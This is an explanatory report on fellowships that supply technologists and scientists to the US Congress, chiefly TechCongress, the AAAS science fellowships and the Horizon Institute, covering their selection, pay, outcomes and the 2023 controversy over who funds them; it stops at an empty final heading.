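# TechCongress and the other suppliers of science and technology expertise to the US Congress

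## How TechCongress works and what Congress lacks

TechCongress is a nonprofit that pays engineers, computer scientists and other technologists to work for about a year in the offices of members and committees of the US Congress. Travis Moore, a former staffer in the House of Representatives, started it in 2015. It had placed nearly 140 people by June 2026, according to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*.

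TechCongress is one of several suppliers. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run science fellowships since 1973, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a newer body, places specialists in AI and biotechnology. Congress also has a technology team inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It once had a whole agency for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment, but defunded it in 1995. Campaigners want to bring it back.

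### Who advises a member of Congress

Every senator and representative has a personal office, whose staff work only for that member. Most personal staff cover many subjects, and they tend to ask committee staff about technical ones. Committee staff work for a congressional committee and do most of the detailed drafting and investigating. In *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign ...*, Irwin (2026) describes how committee staff usually brief the committee's members, and personal staff then interpret the briefing and fit it to their own member's priorities. The majority party hires most committee staff, so in the House the Democrats should take over that hiring in January 2027.

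Both groups get help from the support agencies, nonpartisan bodies inside the legislative branch that serve all of Congress. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers members' questions and writes background reports, GAO audits federal programs, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates what a bill would cost. *Building a 21st Century Congress*, a 2019 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, drew on interviews, surveys and focus groups with more than 140 people. Staffers said that CRS was good at quick overviews and at remembering what Congress had tried before, but that its generalist analysts often covered technology superficially. Several thought of GAO's people as auditors and did not think to ask them background questions.

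The committee staffs that everyone else in Congress relies on have shrunk. House committees employed 1,947 people in 1994, 1,258 in 1995, and 1,170 in 2023, the lowest number in a series that begins in 1977, according to CRS figures charted in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart 2026). Republican candidates had promised to cut committee staff by a third, and the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, did so on his first day in 1995. These totals include all committee staff, so they measure the general capacity to do detailed work and are of little use for judging how many technologists Congress has. As an example of what that capacity makes possible, Lenhart, a TechCongress fellow in 2020, cites a House antitrust subcommittee that collected nearly 1.3 million documents on Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook and interviewed more than 240 people over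 16 months.

Counts of technologists are rougher. In testimony to a House select committee, *Professionalizing & Enriching the Congressional Internship and Fellowship Experience*, Moore (2021) gave a "best estimate" of fewer than twenty among nearly 3,500 legislative staff. Five years later, Irwin found that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, was about to become the first, and the post he advertised in October 2026 was a fellowship. He needs someone in good part because he does not sit on the committees that handle most AI legislation, and members outside those committees are further from the few experts the House has.

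The Belfer Center researchers blamed Congress's lack of science and technology expertise on a mismatch between the information it receives and what it can absorb. On their account, Congress is short of people who can judge information, more than of information itself. It had let its committees and support agencies weaken, and members' offices lacked the money to recruit and keep experienced people. Outsiders supplied plenty of information, but much of it came from people with an interest to defend, was too dense to use, or left the policy implications unclear. One former staffer guessed that an office had asked for only about a tenth of the material it received.

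The diagnosis is plausible, but many of those consulted worked in Congress or made a living by informing it, so they were unlikely to say it needed less expertise. The researchers also dismissed political deadlock rather quickly as a root cause. Lenhart's other example of first-rate committee work is the drafting of a national privacy bill in 2022, which never became law, so better staff work does not guarantee that a bill will pass.

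### From application to office

Moore's account of why he founded TechCongress closely fits the Belfer diagnosis. In 2013, when he was legislative director to Representative Henry Waxman, the House was about to vote on a bill on sharing information about cyber threats. Moore needed to know what counted as personally identifiable information and what it would mean for a company or an agency to anonymize data. He found nobody on the congressional staff who could tell him, so he asked a tech company's lobbyist.

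Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) recounts that Moore's remedy was to copy the Health Policy Fellows program of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which sends doctors and other health workers to Congress for a year. According to the Siegel Family Endowment's *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a case study by one of TechCongress's funders, Moore took his first meetings in January 2015 and expected funding by spring, but didn't get it until November. A crowdfunding campaign had raised only about $8,000, but it led to a profile in the *Washington Post*, which gave him access to foundations and to New America, the think tank that housed the project in its early years. The first class, in 2016, had two fellows.

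Applicants today send two essays, a technology policy memo and a résumé without their name on it, because the first review is anonymous. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, a 20-minute interview, a 45-minute interview and reference checks follow, all within eight to ten weeks. Moore reported 865 applicants across the organization's programs in the year to April 2021, and said in an interview for New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* that 200 to 300 was typical for one cycle. TechCongress has also widened what it means by "technologist". In the first years, Khan writes, selectors looked for degrees or experience in science and engineering; since then they have taken journalists, geneticists and economists, and for 2027 they also want people who know energy, the delivery of public benefits, or how government funds science.

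TechCongress has two fellowship tracks. Early-career fellows have two to six years of experience and serve from January to October, while senior fellows have at least eight years and serve the full calendar year. For the 2027 class, TechCongress (2026) advertised $100,600 for senior fellows and an annual rate of $78,000 for early-career fellows, or $65,000 over ten months. The member's office or committee that hosts a fellow pays none of this.

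The year begins with three weeks of orientation. Fellows learn how a bill moves, which committee has power over what, and how to write a memo or an oversight letter. They also visit academics, advocacy groups and companies that disagree about technology policy. TechCongress reported that in January 2026 former fellows walked the new fellows through two past legislative efforts, on algorithmic accountability and data privacy, and CRS gave the new fellows a tour.

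The fellows then look for a host. TechCongress arranges meetings and advises, but the fellows handle the interviews and largely make the choice. Moore told the Belfer Center researchers in 2019 that the average fellow had offers from eight offices, some pitched by senators in person. TechCongress allows three weeks for the search, although in 2026 it ran through February and March.

TechCongress promises equal numbers of fellows to each party and came fairly close in 2026. It had hoped for up to 20 fellows; 16 arrived in January and 15 took up posts. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists eight fellows in Democratic offices or committee staffs, six in Republican ones, and one on the House Appropriations Committee with no party given. Ten of the 15 chose personal offices. Some of them now work as generalists, although the fellowship exists to supplement generalist staff. The fellow with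 Representative Matt Van Epps, for example, covers space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education.

A fellow reports to a senior staffer and does roughly the same work as other staff: reading bills, writing memos and letters, preparing hearings, and sitting in on meetings with people making requests. One of the first two fellows, J.C. Cannon, had been a program manager at Microsoft. According to a *Washington Monthly* account repeated by the Belfer Center, an industry representative came to his committee to complain that putting ID numbers on medical devices would be very hard. Cannon asked about the data schema and interfaces involved, said it sounded like a day's work, and offered to talk it through, and the representative soon left.

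### Does a useful fellow lead to a permanent job?

TechCongress hopes that congressional offices will create staff posts for technologists after seeing what a fellow can do in a year. In 2018 Moore commissioned an outside consultant, David Shorr, to review the fellowships. For *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), Shorr interviewed ten fellows from the first three classes and seven of the senior staffers who had supervised them (four Democrats and three Republicans).

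Seven of the ten fellows had worked on letters to agencies or companies, six on hearings and five on office meetings. Only two had worked on bills. Fellows could take on real responsibility within two months if they watched how their colleagues worked. They did best in meetings with lobbyists and other visitors, where Shorr calls them "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors." Offices usually took a fellow because of the member's committee assignments. One dissenting fellow, who had a background in policy, attributed their success to being "an activist more than a technologist" and thought that most engineers know far more than an office can use. Another worried about speaking too confidently outside his specialty. One supervisor preferred TechCongress fellows to AAAS fellows, who the supervisor thought had trouble leaving their research field behind.

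All of this is useful for understanding how fellows help, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the program succeeds. Shorr states that the project was not designed to judge performance or look for weaknesses, and criticisms of TechCongress's operations went into a separate, confidential report. He interviewed nobody from an office that had turned a fellow down. In 2018, the only evidence for the theory itself was that Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz had each kept a fellow on as permanent staff.

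Moore had first imagined technologists serving a tour of duty and then leaving, but by 2023 he wanted the fellowship to lead to staff jobs, because people got so much better with time. He told the Siegel Family Endowment that a fellow who produces one unit of work in the first year produces three in the second, nine in the third and 27 in the fourth, though these figures are illustrative and nobody measured them. He estimated that with about 60 technologists on staff, Congress could have one in the room whenever it discussed policy, and he hoped to reach that number by 2026. In late 2023 there were just under 30.

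The later counts measure something slightly different, the number of fellows Congress has hired over a decade, including any who have since left. TechCongress reported in June 2025 that 30 of its 123 fellows to date had become full-time congressional staff. In December 2025, TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* raised this to 35 of 130 by adding five of the year's 14 fellows. That is 27 percent overall and 36 percent for the 2025 class, which is impressive for jobs that often pay far less than industry. *From Fellows to Staffers* describes all 35 as "serving" but doesn't subtract anyone who has left since the earlier count, so its total cannot show that the target of 60 is close.

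Not every hire means a new technology post. Of the five hires in 2025, one became a technical policy advisor to a Senate committee, as the theory predicts. Another became a legislative assistant covering issues from labor and trade to consumer protection, with emerging technologies listed last. Any House office has a job like that. Having a technologist in it may be quite valuable, but the office may well have had the vacancy anyway.

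TechCongress gives differing figures for where its alumni go. On its application page for the 2027 class, it says that about a third stay in government, in Congress or the executive branch, a third go to civil society groups or think tanks, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy. TechCongress' *About Us* says that "over two-thirds" stay in the public sector. That figure probably includes social impact work, since a 2025 TechCongress post gives two-thirds for the "public sector and social impact spaces" together, so the one-third figure is the better one for government.

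Even a perfect count would not show what these people would have done without the fellowship. Someone who applies for a year in Congress at a large pay cut already wants to work in public policy, and might have found another way in. The People Lab, also at Harvard, studied this problem in *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, which covers more than 2,000 applicants to four public service fellowships and compares the careers of fellows with those of finalists who did not become fellows. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after the program. The gap later narrowed but remained eight years after the program's start. The result is encouraging for fellowships in general but only suggestive for TechCongress, which was not among the four. TechCongress interviews finalists every year and turns some of them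 down, so it could run the same comparison.

That would settle whether the fellowship brings people into government. To see whether it also changes the offices, the natural comparison is between offices that hosted a fellow and offices that wanted one but lost out. If fellows still get several offers each, many offices should have lost out. So far there are only hints. Wyden and Schatz, who made the first two permanent hires, both took a TechCongress fellow again in 2026. Having one technologist may have made those offices want more, or a reliable supply of free experts may make an office feel less need to pay for its own.

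Moore also told the Siegel Family Endowment that the Senate Judiciary Committee held four hearings on technology in the two years before Mark Zuckerberg testified in 2018, and had already held eleven in the Congress sitting when he spoke. He found the questions to a Facebook whistleblower in 2021 and to OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 much more thoughtful than those to Zuckerberg. Technologists on staff may have helped increase the number of hearings and improve the questions. But ChatGPT came out in 2022, and Congress would have held hearings on AI the next year even without technologists on staff.

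### Schemes that grew out of the fellowship

Some of TechCongress's influence may come from what others built after seeing it. Moore described two cases in his 2021 testimony. In one, Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen wrote a Technology and National Security Fellowship, "modeled on TechCongress," into the defense authorization act for 2020. When Moore testified, the fellowship's first full class was due in Congress that fall. The law lets the Defense Department place people with science and engineering degrees for a year in the department or in a congressional office that works on defense. Those who go to Congress need at least three years of relevant experience, and the government pays them.

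Public money removes the dependence on private donors but creates a dependence on the Defense Department. Under the act, the program's purpose is to increase the number of technically trained people the department employs. The program also places its participants in congressional offices that are supposed to oversee the department. Some staffers in the Belfer Center interviews were similarly uneasy about relying on agencies for technical help.

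The other case was the Congressional Digital Service, a one-time team of TechCongress fellows who worked with the House's modernization committee on the digital problems of the pandemic. They worked on Congress's own systems instead of advising on policy. TechCongress credits its fellows with helping to create a tool for submitting bills electronically and another for digital signatures, and with supporting the creation of a permanent House Digital Service. If that credit is fair, this is the clearest example of a temporary fellowship contributing to a permanent institution, though that institution maintains software and does not help members decide how to vote.

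In the same testimony, Moore asked for rules on fellowships, including his own. CRS had warned in 2019 that no central list of congressional fellowships existed. Moore wanted a public register of every externally funded fellow, listing the original source of the money, any organization it passed through, the amount, and the office where the fellow works. He also wanted Congress to bar fellows from lobbying that office for a year after they leave.

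## The AAAS science fellowships, the model that came first

Congress had been borrowing experts for a year at someone else's expense long before Moore took up the idea. In 1973, AAAS, the scientific society that publishes the journal *Science*, placed seven fellows in congressional offices. AAAS's *Program History* puts the number of alumni at 4,645, though many of them served in federal agencies, which joined the program later.

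### The founders' plan

Several professional societies started the program together. *Four years of Congressional Science Fellows*, a 1977 paper by two of the organizers, Scribner and Shoaf, describes two purposes, which people in the program called "arrogant" and "humble." The arrogant purpose was to supply expertise that Congress lacked, and the humble one was to teach scientists how policy gets made, since they had a lot to learn about it.

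The organizers also saw the program partly as a way to show, over five to seven years, that scientists could do well in Congress. They thought Congress would then start hiring scientists for regular staff jobs and might set up its own fellowship, while a smaller outside program continued. Moore had much the same theory for TechCongress four decades later.

Of the 37 fellows who had finished by January 1977, 18 had gone into public policy or public service. About 35 percent of former fellows had stayed on as congressional staff, compared with the 27 percent TechCongress reports for its first decade. The two rates are hard to compare because the fellows faced different job markets. Academic jobs in physics were scarce in the 1970s, and the physicists were the most likely to stay. One of them, Benjamin Cooper, left Iowa State University when he was about to get tenure and took a job with a Senate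 committee. He observed that physicists would have to look beyond universities for work. A software engineer finishing a year with TechCongress usually has well-paid alternatives.

The rest of the plan was never carried out. Both houses passed a resolution in 1976 applauding the fellows, but Congress did not start a science fellowship of its own. The nearest equivalent is the defense fellowship that the Defense Department runs on the TechCongress model. Scribner and Shoaf already saw why Congress might not start one. Members disagreed about how large their staffs should be, other professions would want the same treatment, and the public might think Congress was catering to a special interest.

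This is a discouraging precedent for TechCongress. Offices have hired individual fellows for half a century, and Congress still depends on outsiders to pay for the next ones. Congress might have employed even fewer scientists without the program, so the precedent doesn't refute Moore's theory. But it suggests that a good demonstration is not enough to make Congress take over the cost.

### Societies pay for Congress, agencies for themselves

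AAAS coordinates the program, but about 30 partner societies help run it, and they select and pay most of the congressional fellows. The American Geophysical Union (AGU) has sponsored congressional fellows since 1977. According to AGU's *Review Process*, a committee of former fellows and members with policy experience reads the applications, interviews finalists and selects the fellows. AGU pays a monthly stipend and covers moving, work travel and health insurance. Its fellows must be AGU members, and they write about their year for AGU's publications.

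After the societies choose their fellows, AAAS runs a two-week orientation for them, starting just after Labor Day. The fellows then interview with offices and accept an offer. According to AGU, its 2020–21 fellow, Anja Brandon, wrote legislation on plastics in the office of Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat.

The agency fellows are a separate and larger group, and the host agencies pay for them. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) gives 148 fellows for 2025–26: 102 in the executive branch, 38 in Congress, six in a pilot scheme outside government, one at the research center for the federal courts, and one in a fellowship named after the oceanographer Roger Revelle.

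A year earlier the class had numbered 281. AAAS does not break down the loss of 133 fellows, but it is more than three times the number of fellows in Congress, so most of it must have come from the agencies. AAAS gives no cause either, but the likely one is the Trump administration's cuts to the agencies that had been paying for fellows. Shortly before the administration took office, EPA (2024) described an agreement with AAAS under which the Environmental Protection Agency had sponsored fellows since 1981. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* does not include the EPA among the host agencies for 2026–27, nor the US Agency for International Development, a former host that the administration dismantled in 2025. Fifteen agencies and bureaus remain, including NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Defense Department.

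Rashada Alexander, the fellowships' director, said in an alumni newsletter in early 2025 that disruption in the federal government was affecting both current fellows and the incoming class (AAAS, 2025). That spring AAAS began looking for private organizations to host fellows, which led to the pilot scheme. Meanwhile, 10,109 federal employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left their agencies between December 2024 and the end of 2025, according to Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science*.

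The congressional fellows were less exposed because societies and foundations fund them. But many members of these societies depend on federal research grants, and a society that loses members or income may decide it can't afford a fellow.

### AAAS and TechCongress compared

AAAS's congressional fellows have no single stipend because each society sets its own terms. The American Educational Research Association (AERA) pays $70,000 for twelve months to fellows with up to seven years of full-time work since their doctorate, and $80,000 to those with more. TechCongress pays slightly more per month than AERA at the junior level and about $20,000 a year more at the senior level.

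| | AAAS congressional fellows | TechCongress fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Doctorate, or a master's and long experience for engineers; some societies are more flexible | No doctorate needed |
| Fields | Natural and social sciences, engineering, health | Computing and engineering at first; now also genetics, economics, energy and others |
| Career stage | All, from new doctorates upward | Early-career (two to six years) or senior (at least eight) |
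| Stipend | Set by each society; $70,000 or $80,000 at AERA | $65,000 for ten months or $100,600 for twelve |
| Term | September to August | January to October or December |
| Who selects | The sponsoring society, or AAAS for those it sponsors | TechCongress |
| Who pays | Societies, AAAS and foundations | Mainly foundations |
| Party balance | Fellows may choose either party | Equal numbers promised; eight Democratic and six Republican hosts in 2026, and one with no party listed |
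| Number in Congress | 38 in 2025–26 | 15 in 2026 |

The best-known difference between the AAAS fellowships and TechCongress is the degree requirement, but it is less strict than it seems. AAAS describes its fellows as doctoral-level scientists and very experienced engineers with master's degrees. AGU aims its fellowship at geoscientists with doctorates but sets no minimum level of education. TechCongress welcomes people who have just finished a doctorate, so a new PhD in computer science could apply to both TechCongress and AAAS.

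A doctorate may still help a fellow to be taken seriously. In a 2020 follow-up to its first study, the Belfer Center reported that most of the people it consulted thought junior scientists and engineers would be less useful in Congress than experienced ones, who would seem more capable and credible. That counts in favor of AAAS's rule and TechCongress's senior track, but against TechCongress's early-career track. But credentials are only a rough guide to usefulness. J.C. Cannon could see through the complaint about medical devices because of what he had learned at Microsoft, which a doctorate would not have taught him.

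Start dates matter most after an election. When a chamber changes hands, as the House is due to in January 2027, an AAAS fellow who joined a committee's majority staff in September ends up on the minority side four months later. A fellow whose member lost or retired may need a new host a third of the way through the fellowship year. TechCongress's 2027 fellows will choose their offices after the new Congress has organized. Because of the different start dates, the two programs also seldom approach the same office in the same month. Their latest classes total 53 fellows, and Congress has 535 voting members plus its committees, so the programs have little reason to compete for hosts.

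AAAS leaves party balance to the fellows' own choices. In an account published by AGU (2023), one fellow wrote that offices of either party were open to them and that a member's political values were part of the fit. Scribner and Shoaf's list of early hosts in the 1970s includes 14 placements in the personal offices of Democrats and seven in those of Republicans, about the ratio of seats in the House for much of the decade. AAAS does not appear to publish a party split for its current fellows. TechCongress has gone further by promising equal numbers for the two parties, which might reasonably matter to a Republican office deciding whether to trust an outside expert.

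### Did Moore set out to fill a gap that AAAS had left?

Moore's own account of founding TechCongress starts with the lobbyist he had to ask for help, and the program he copied was a health fellowship. He does not appear to have said that he founded it for the programmers whom AAAS turned away because they lacked a doctorate. None of the aims set out in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* refers to AAAS or to degrees.

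TechCongress nevertheless reaches people who would struggle to get an AAAS fellowship. Its *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists Jeremy Yu, a technology consultant with a bachelor's degree in political science, who joined the office of Representative Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican.

The two programs have since grown more alike. The 2026 TechCongress class included people with a background in climate resilience, and some of its fellows cover energy policy. For 2027, TechCongress is looking for fellows who know energy or how government funds science, subjects that AGU and the physicists have covered since the 1970s. AAAS, meanwhile, has added a cohort of AI specialists in Congress, which technology companies helped to pay for and which had six members in 2025–26. For 2026–27, according to the call reposted in Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now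 Open* (2025), people could apply to the AI cohort directly, and AAAS asked for nominees from industry as well as universities.

An AI researcher with a doctorate and a few years at a company is now a natural candidate for either program. The overlap is still small compared with Congress's shortage of technical expertise, and the Belfer Center researchers made expanding both fellowships a single recommendation. If the programs start to compete, they will probably compete for these applicants and for the foundations that might fund them.

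### Evidence that the fellows make a difference

William Moomaw, an early AAAS fellow, played a key part in Congress's work on fluorocarbons and the ozone layer. He warned that so many people shape a bill before it passes that a fellow often can't recognize his own contribution, let alone claim credit for it. It is even harder to trace what a fellow prevented, such as a badly timed hearing or an ill-considered position, though Arthur Silverstein, another early fellow, thought this was some of the most valuable work fellows did.

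The AAAS alumni page reports that 88 percent of former fellows gained lasting professional connections and 76 percent continued to advocate for specific policies, but it doesn't explain how AAAS arrived at these numbers. Even if the numbers are right, they describe what the fellows got out of the year, not how Congress benefited.

The best study addresses the narrower question of whether fellows use science differently from the ordinary staff they work beside. In *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) summarized their comparison of legislative staff with science and engineering fellows, most of whom served in personal offices. They distinguished substantive use of science, which helps an office decide on a policy, from strategic use, which supports a position the office already holds. They expected fellows to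 face fewer obstacles, such as a lack of time or contacts, and to make more substantive use of science.

Fellows found science easier to use, as the first prediction said they would. The second prediction failed, because fellows used science mostly to back up settled positions, in almost exactly the same proportions as the staff. This evidence suggests that a fellow makes an office better at what it was already doing, and that the office's habits change the fellow more than the fellow changes them.

 

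The study's disappointing result is easier to believe because its authors might be expected to favor the program. Two of them have worked for AAAS, and Akerlof is a former AGU fellow. The study is also stronger evidence than TechCongress has, because Shorr's 2018 review drew on 17 interviews and had no comparison group. But the study measures how people use science, and it can't show whether any law or hearing improved as a result.

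*Training researchers to engage in policy in the United States* (Akerlof, Schenk and colleagues, 2025) found few studies of programs like these, but it describes a firmer test, an experiment in which the Research-to-Policy Collaboration at Pennsylvania State University trained researchers and paired them with randomly chosen congressional offices. Those offices used more research in their legislation than the others did, and reported valuing it more. Such an experiment would be hard to run on fellowships, because fellows and offices choose each other, and an office that wins a fellow may have cared more about science to begin with.

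### Working together in the states

The clearest connection between AAAS and TechCongress concerns state legislatures. California started the first state fellowship modeled on the AAAS program in 2009, and other states followed. By 2024, Akerlof, Schenk and colleagues had listed 174 American programs that train researchers to take part in policy, 57 percent of them based in the states.

On October 21 and 22, 2025, TechCongress and S&T Impact Advisory Group, which supports state science advice programs, brought fellowship leaders and partners from 13 states to Washington. They held the meeting with AAAS, just before its annual policy forum. The organizers wanted to add technology specialists to state fellowships, some of which were still raising their first money. Participants named fundraising as their biggest problem. Aleena Khan of TechCongress and Mehrab Sarwar, who directs recruitment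 for the AAAS fellowships, each explained how they find applicants.

So the two organizations were willing to share recruiting methods with newcomers, but they do not appear to have announced a formal partnership with each other in Congress. They run separate orientations, four months apart, and there is no sign of a joint alumni network.

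## The Horizon fellowship and the dispute over who pays for fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service resembles TechCongress more closely than AAAS does. It is young, does not require a doctorate, and recruits people who know technologies that Congress has only recently started to regulate. But it started with funding from a single grantmaker with strong views on AI. That put Horizon at the center of a 2023 argument over whether private donors should pay people who work for Congress.

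### One grantmaker's pilot

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a grantmaker funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In January 2022 it put $2.87 million into a Technology Policy Fellowship for 15 people working on AI or biosecurity, or about $191,000 per fellow, including grants to some of the hosts and the cost of running the program. Only two fellows went to Congress, one to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the other to a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, and three to federal agencies.

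The organizers, who had been consultants to Open Philanthropy, set up Horizon in 2022 and took over paying the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, one of the founders, became executive director. By early 2026 Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing another 35, its largest class, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. The new class is more than twice the size of TechCongress's 2026 class, but Horizon divides its fellows among Congress, the executive branch and think tanks.

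The Horizon Institute for Public Service (2025) offered its 2026 fellows $113,000 a year and $15,000 toward health care for a twelve-month term, with a second term possible. Recent graduates can join a junior version of the think tank track, which lasts six months and pays at an annual rate of $75,000. Training ran from January to March 2026 and was part-time and mostly remote so that fellows could keep their jobs. Opportunity Desk lists April and May as the months for finding a host, and work began in the summer. Applications for the 2027 class closed on August 30, 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

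### Overlap with TechCongress

Horizon covers fewer subjects than TechCongress but takes a wider range of people. TechCongress expects applicants to have built or analyzed technology, or carried out technology policy. Horizon has taken historians, lawyers and doctors. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* lists coursework or "deep self-study" as acceptable evidence that an applicant knows a technology.

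Horizon advertises a "100% placement success rate", meaning that every fellow found a host at the start. TechCongress makes the same claim, although one of its 2026 fellows did not take up a post. Their figures for fellows' later careers measure different things. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, says that every Horizon fellow who had finished the program stayed in policy or public service. A think tank job counts, so a fellow can meet this standard without ever working for the government. TechCongress's 27 percent includes only full-time jobs on congressional staff. TechCongress might also get close to 100 percent under Horizon's definition, since it says that even alumni who return to industry take jobs closer to policy.

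TechCongress and Horizon are on friendly terms. Photographs from TechCongress show fellows from both programs touring Capitol Hill together in January 2026 and attending TechCongress's launch event on January 29. TechCongress mentions Horizon only in the captions and describes no formal arrangement. It isn't clear which Horizon fellows came, because Horizon's new class was still training remotely. TechCongress holds the launch event to introduce its fellows to offices that might host them, so it would be unlikely to let Horizon's fellows in if it were worried about losing hosts to Horizon.

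Past placements also suggest that hosts are not scarce. In 2023 the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee each had fellows from both programs, though the two programs' fellows may have worked for different parties. Heinrich and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, each took an AI fellow from AAAS while already hosting one from Horizon.

Competition for applicants is more likely, though nobody has published figures on how many people apply to both programs. Horizon pays better, especially early in a career. An engineer with four years of experience would get an annual rate of $78,000 in TechCongress's 2027 class, while Horizon offered $113,000 for its Congress track in 2026. Horizon can also offer a second year. TechCongress's advantages are its broader choice of subjects and, for applicants who care about them, its funding rules.

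The programs might also compete for donors, but Horizon's growth had not visibly hurt TechCongress by the end of 2024. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Techcongress Foundation* show that TechCongress's income rose every year, from $2.5 million in 2021 to $4.6 million in 2024.

TechCongress once offered placements in federal agencies, as Horizon does, through a 12-month AI Safety Fellowship in 2024. It described the fellowship as a one-time program to show agencies why they should hire such people. Fellows needed at least seven years of experience and would earn $190,000, nearly twice a senior congressional fellow's stipend. They would start in August or September, and their main task would be to help carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

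TechCongress promised "several" placements in *AI Security Fellowship*, a later page that uses a new name for the same program. It doesn't appear to have said how many it made or who paid for them. One fellow, the former Boeing engineer Trishala Chaudhary, joined the Department of Energy. TechCongress' page *Trishala Chaudhary* describes her work there as accelerating AI innovation for American competitiveness, which is quite different from the original aim. This may be because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

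### The case against Horizon's donors

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Heinrich, Rounds and Indiana Republican Todd Young, the three main allies of then-Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring AI developers to get a license. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

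Critics objected partly to Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench such companies because few others could comply.

They also objected to the ideas associated with Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Many effective altruists worry that AI could wipe out humanity. Raji feared that this concern would distract Congress from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought the choice of subject mattered a great deal because Congress might pass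 only one AI law before losing interest.

Politico documented the fellows' funding and placements well but had much less on what they had done. Open Philanthropy's description of the fellowship mentioned drafting legislation, and photographs showed two Horizon fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI. The article didn't show a donor instructing a fellow, or a fellow changing a bill to suit a donor. Some hosts described fairly ordinary work. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow, whom the committee later hired, had worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

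The financial charge is the weaker one. Open Philanthropy's money for OpenAI was a grant and bought no shares, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing, although OpenAI's chief executive had asked for it. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, argued that licensing would burden the biggest companies most. Many AI experts disagreed with him, but their disagreement was about the policy's effects rather than the donors' motives.

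The charge about ideas is harder to dismiss. Zwetsloot said that Horizon had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks." The same document promised ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Still, a donor can influence Congress without choosing any fellows. By paying for specialists in AI and biosecurity, Open Philanthropy gave Congress more people working on the subjects it considered most dangerous. Congress benefits if those dangers are real, but the donor has still helped set the agenda.

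David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, complained that Horizon seemed to mask where the money came from. Fortune (2023) called Open Philanthropy's influence covert, which is too strong, since Horizon listed its fellows and their hosts on its website and Open Philanthropy published the 2022 grant. But Skaggs's complaint was fair, because Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since then, and Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from its first donor.

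### Technology companies and the AAAS cohort

Zwetsloot and Levine both answered the criticism by pointing out that AAAS and TechCongress paid fellows too. Seven weeks later, Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35 percent of the money for six AAAS AI fellows in the Senate. Horizon had also contributed $150,000 in what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds."

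The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised Microsoft's chief executive as well as OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, he told the head of AAAS, Sudip Parikh, that Congress would need AI specialists before the next regular class of fellows arrived in September 2024. Mundie then wrote to friends, many of whom ran technology companies, to ask for money. AAAS put the program together in about two months and placed the fellows in October. Two of the six had worked for large technology companies.

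AAAS said that the companies could not influence which fellows it chose or where they went, and Bordelon found no evidence that they had. The companies also did not pay for the rest of the AAAS program that year. Still, the conflict of interest is clearer here than at Horizon, because these companies would have to obey any law the fellows worked on. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, asked how people would feel if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. Mundie replied that good policy requires talking to the people who build the technology. That is a good reason for Congress to consult companies, as it constantly does, but it does little to justify having them pay the staff who do the consulting.

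The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had a cruder arrangement, with two technology fellows in House offices, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Both companies denied having any say in who the fellows were or where they worked. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology policy group, thought the arrangement was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical.

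### What the rules cover

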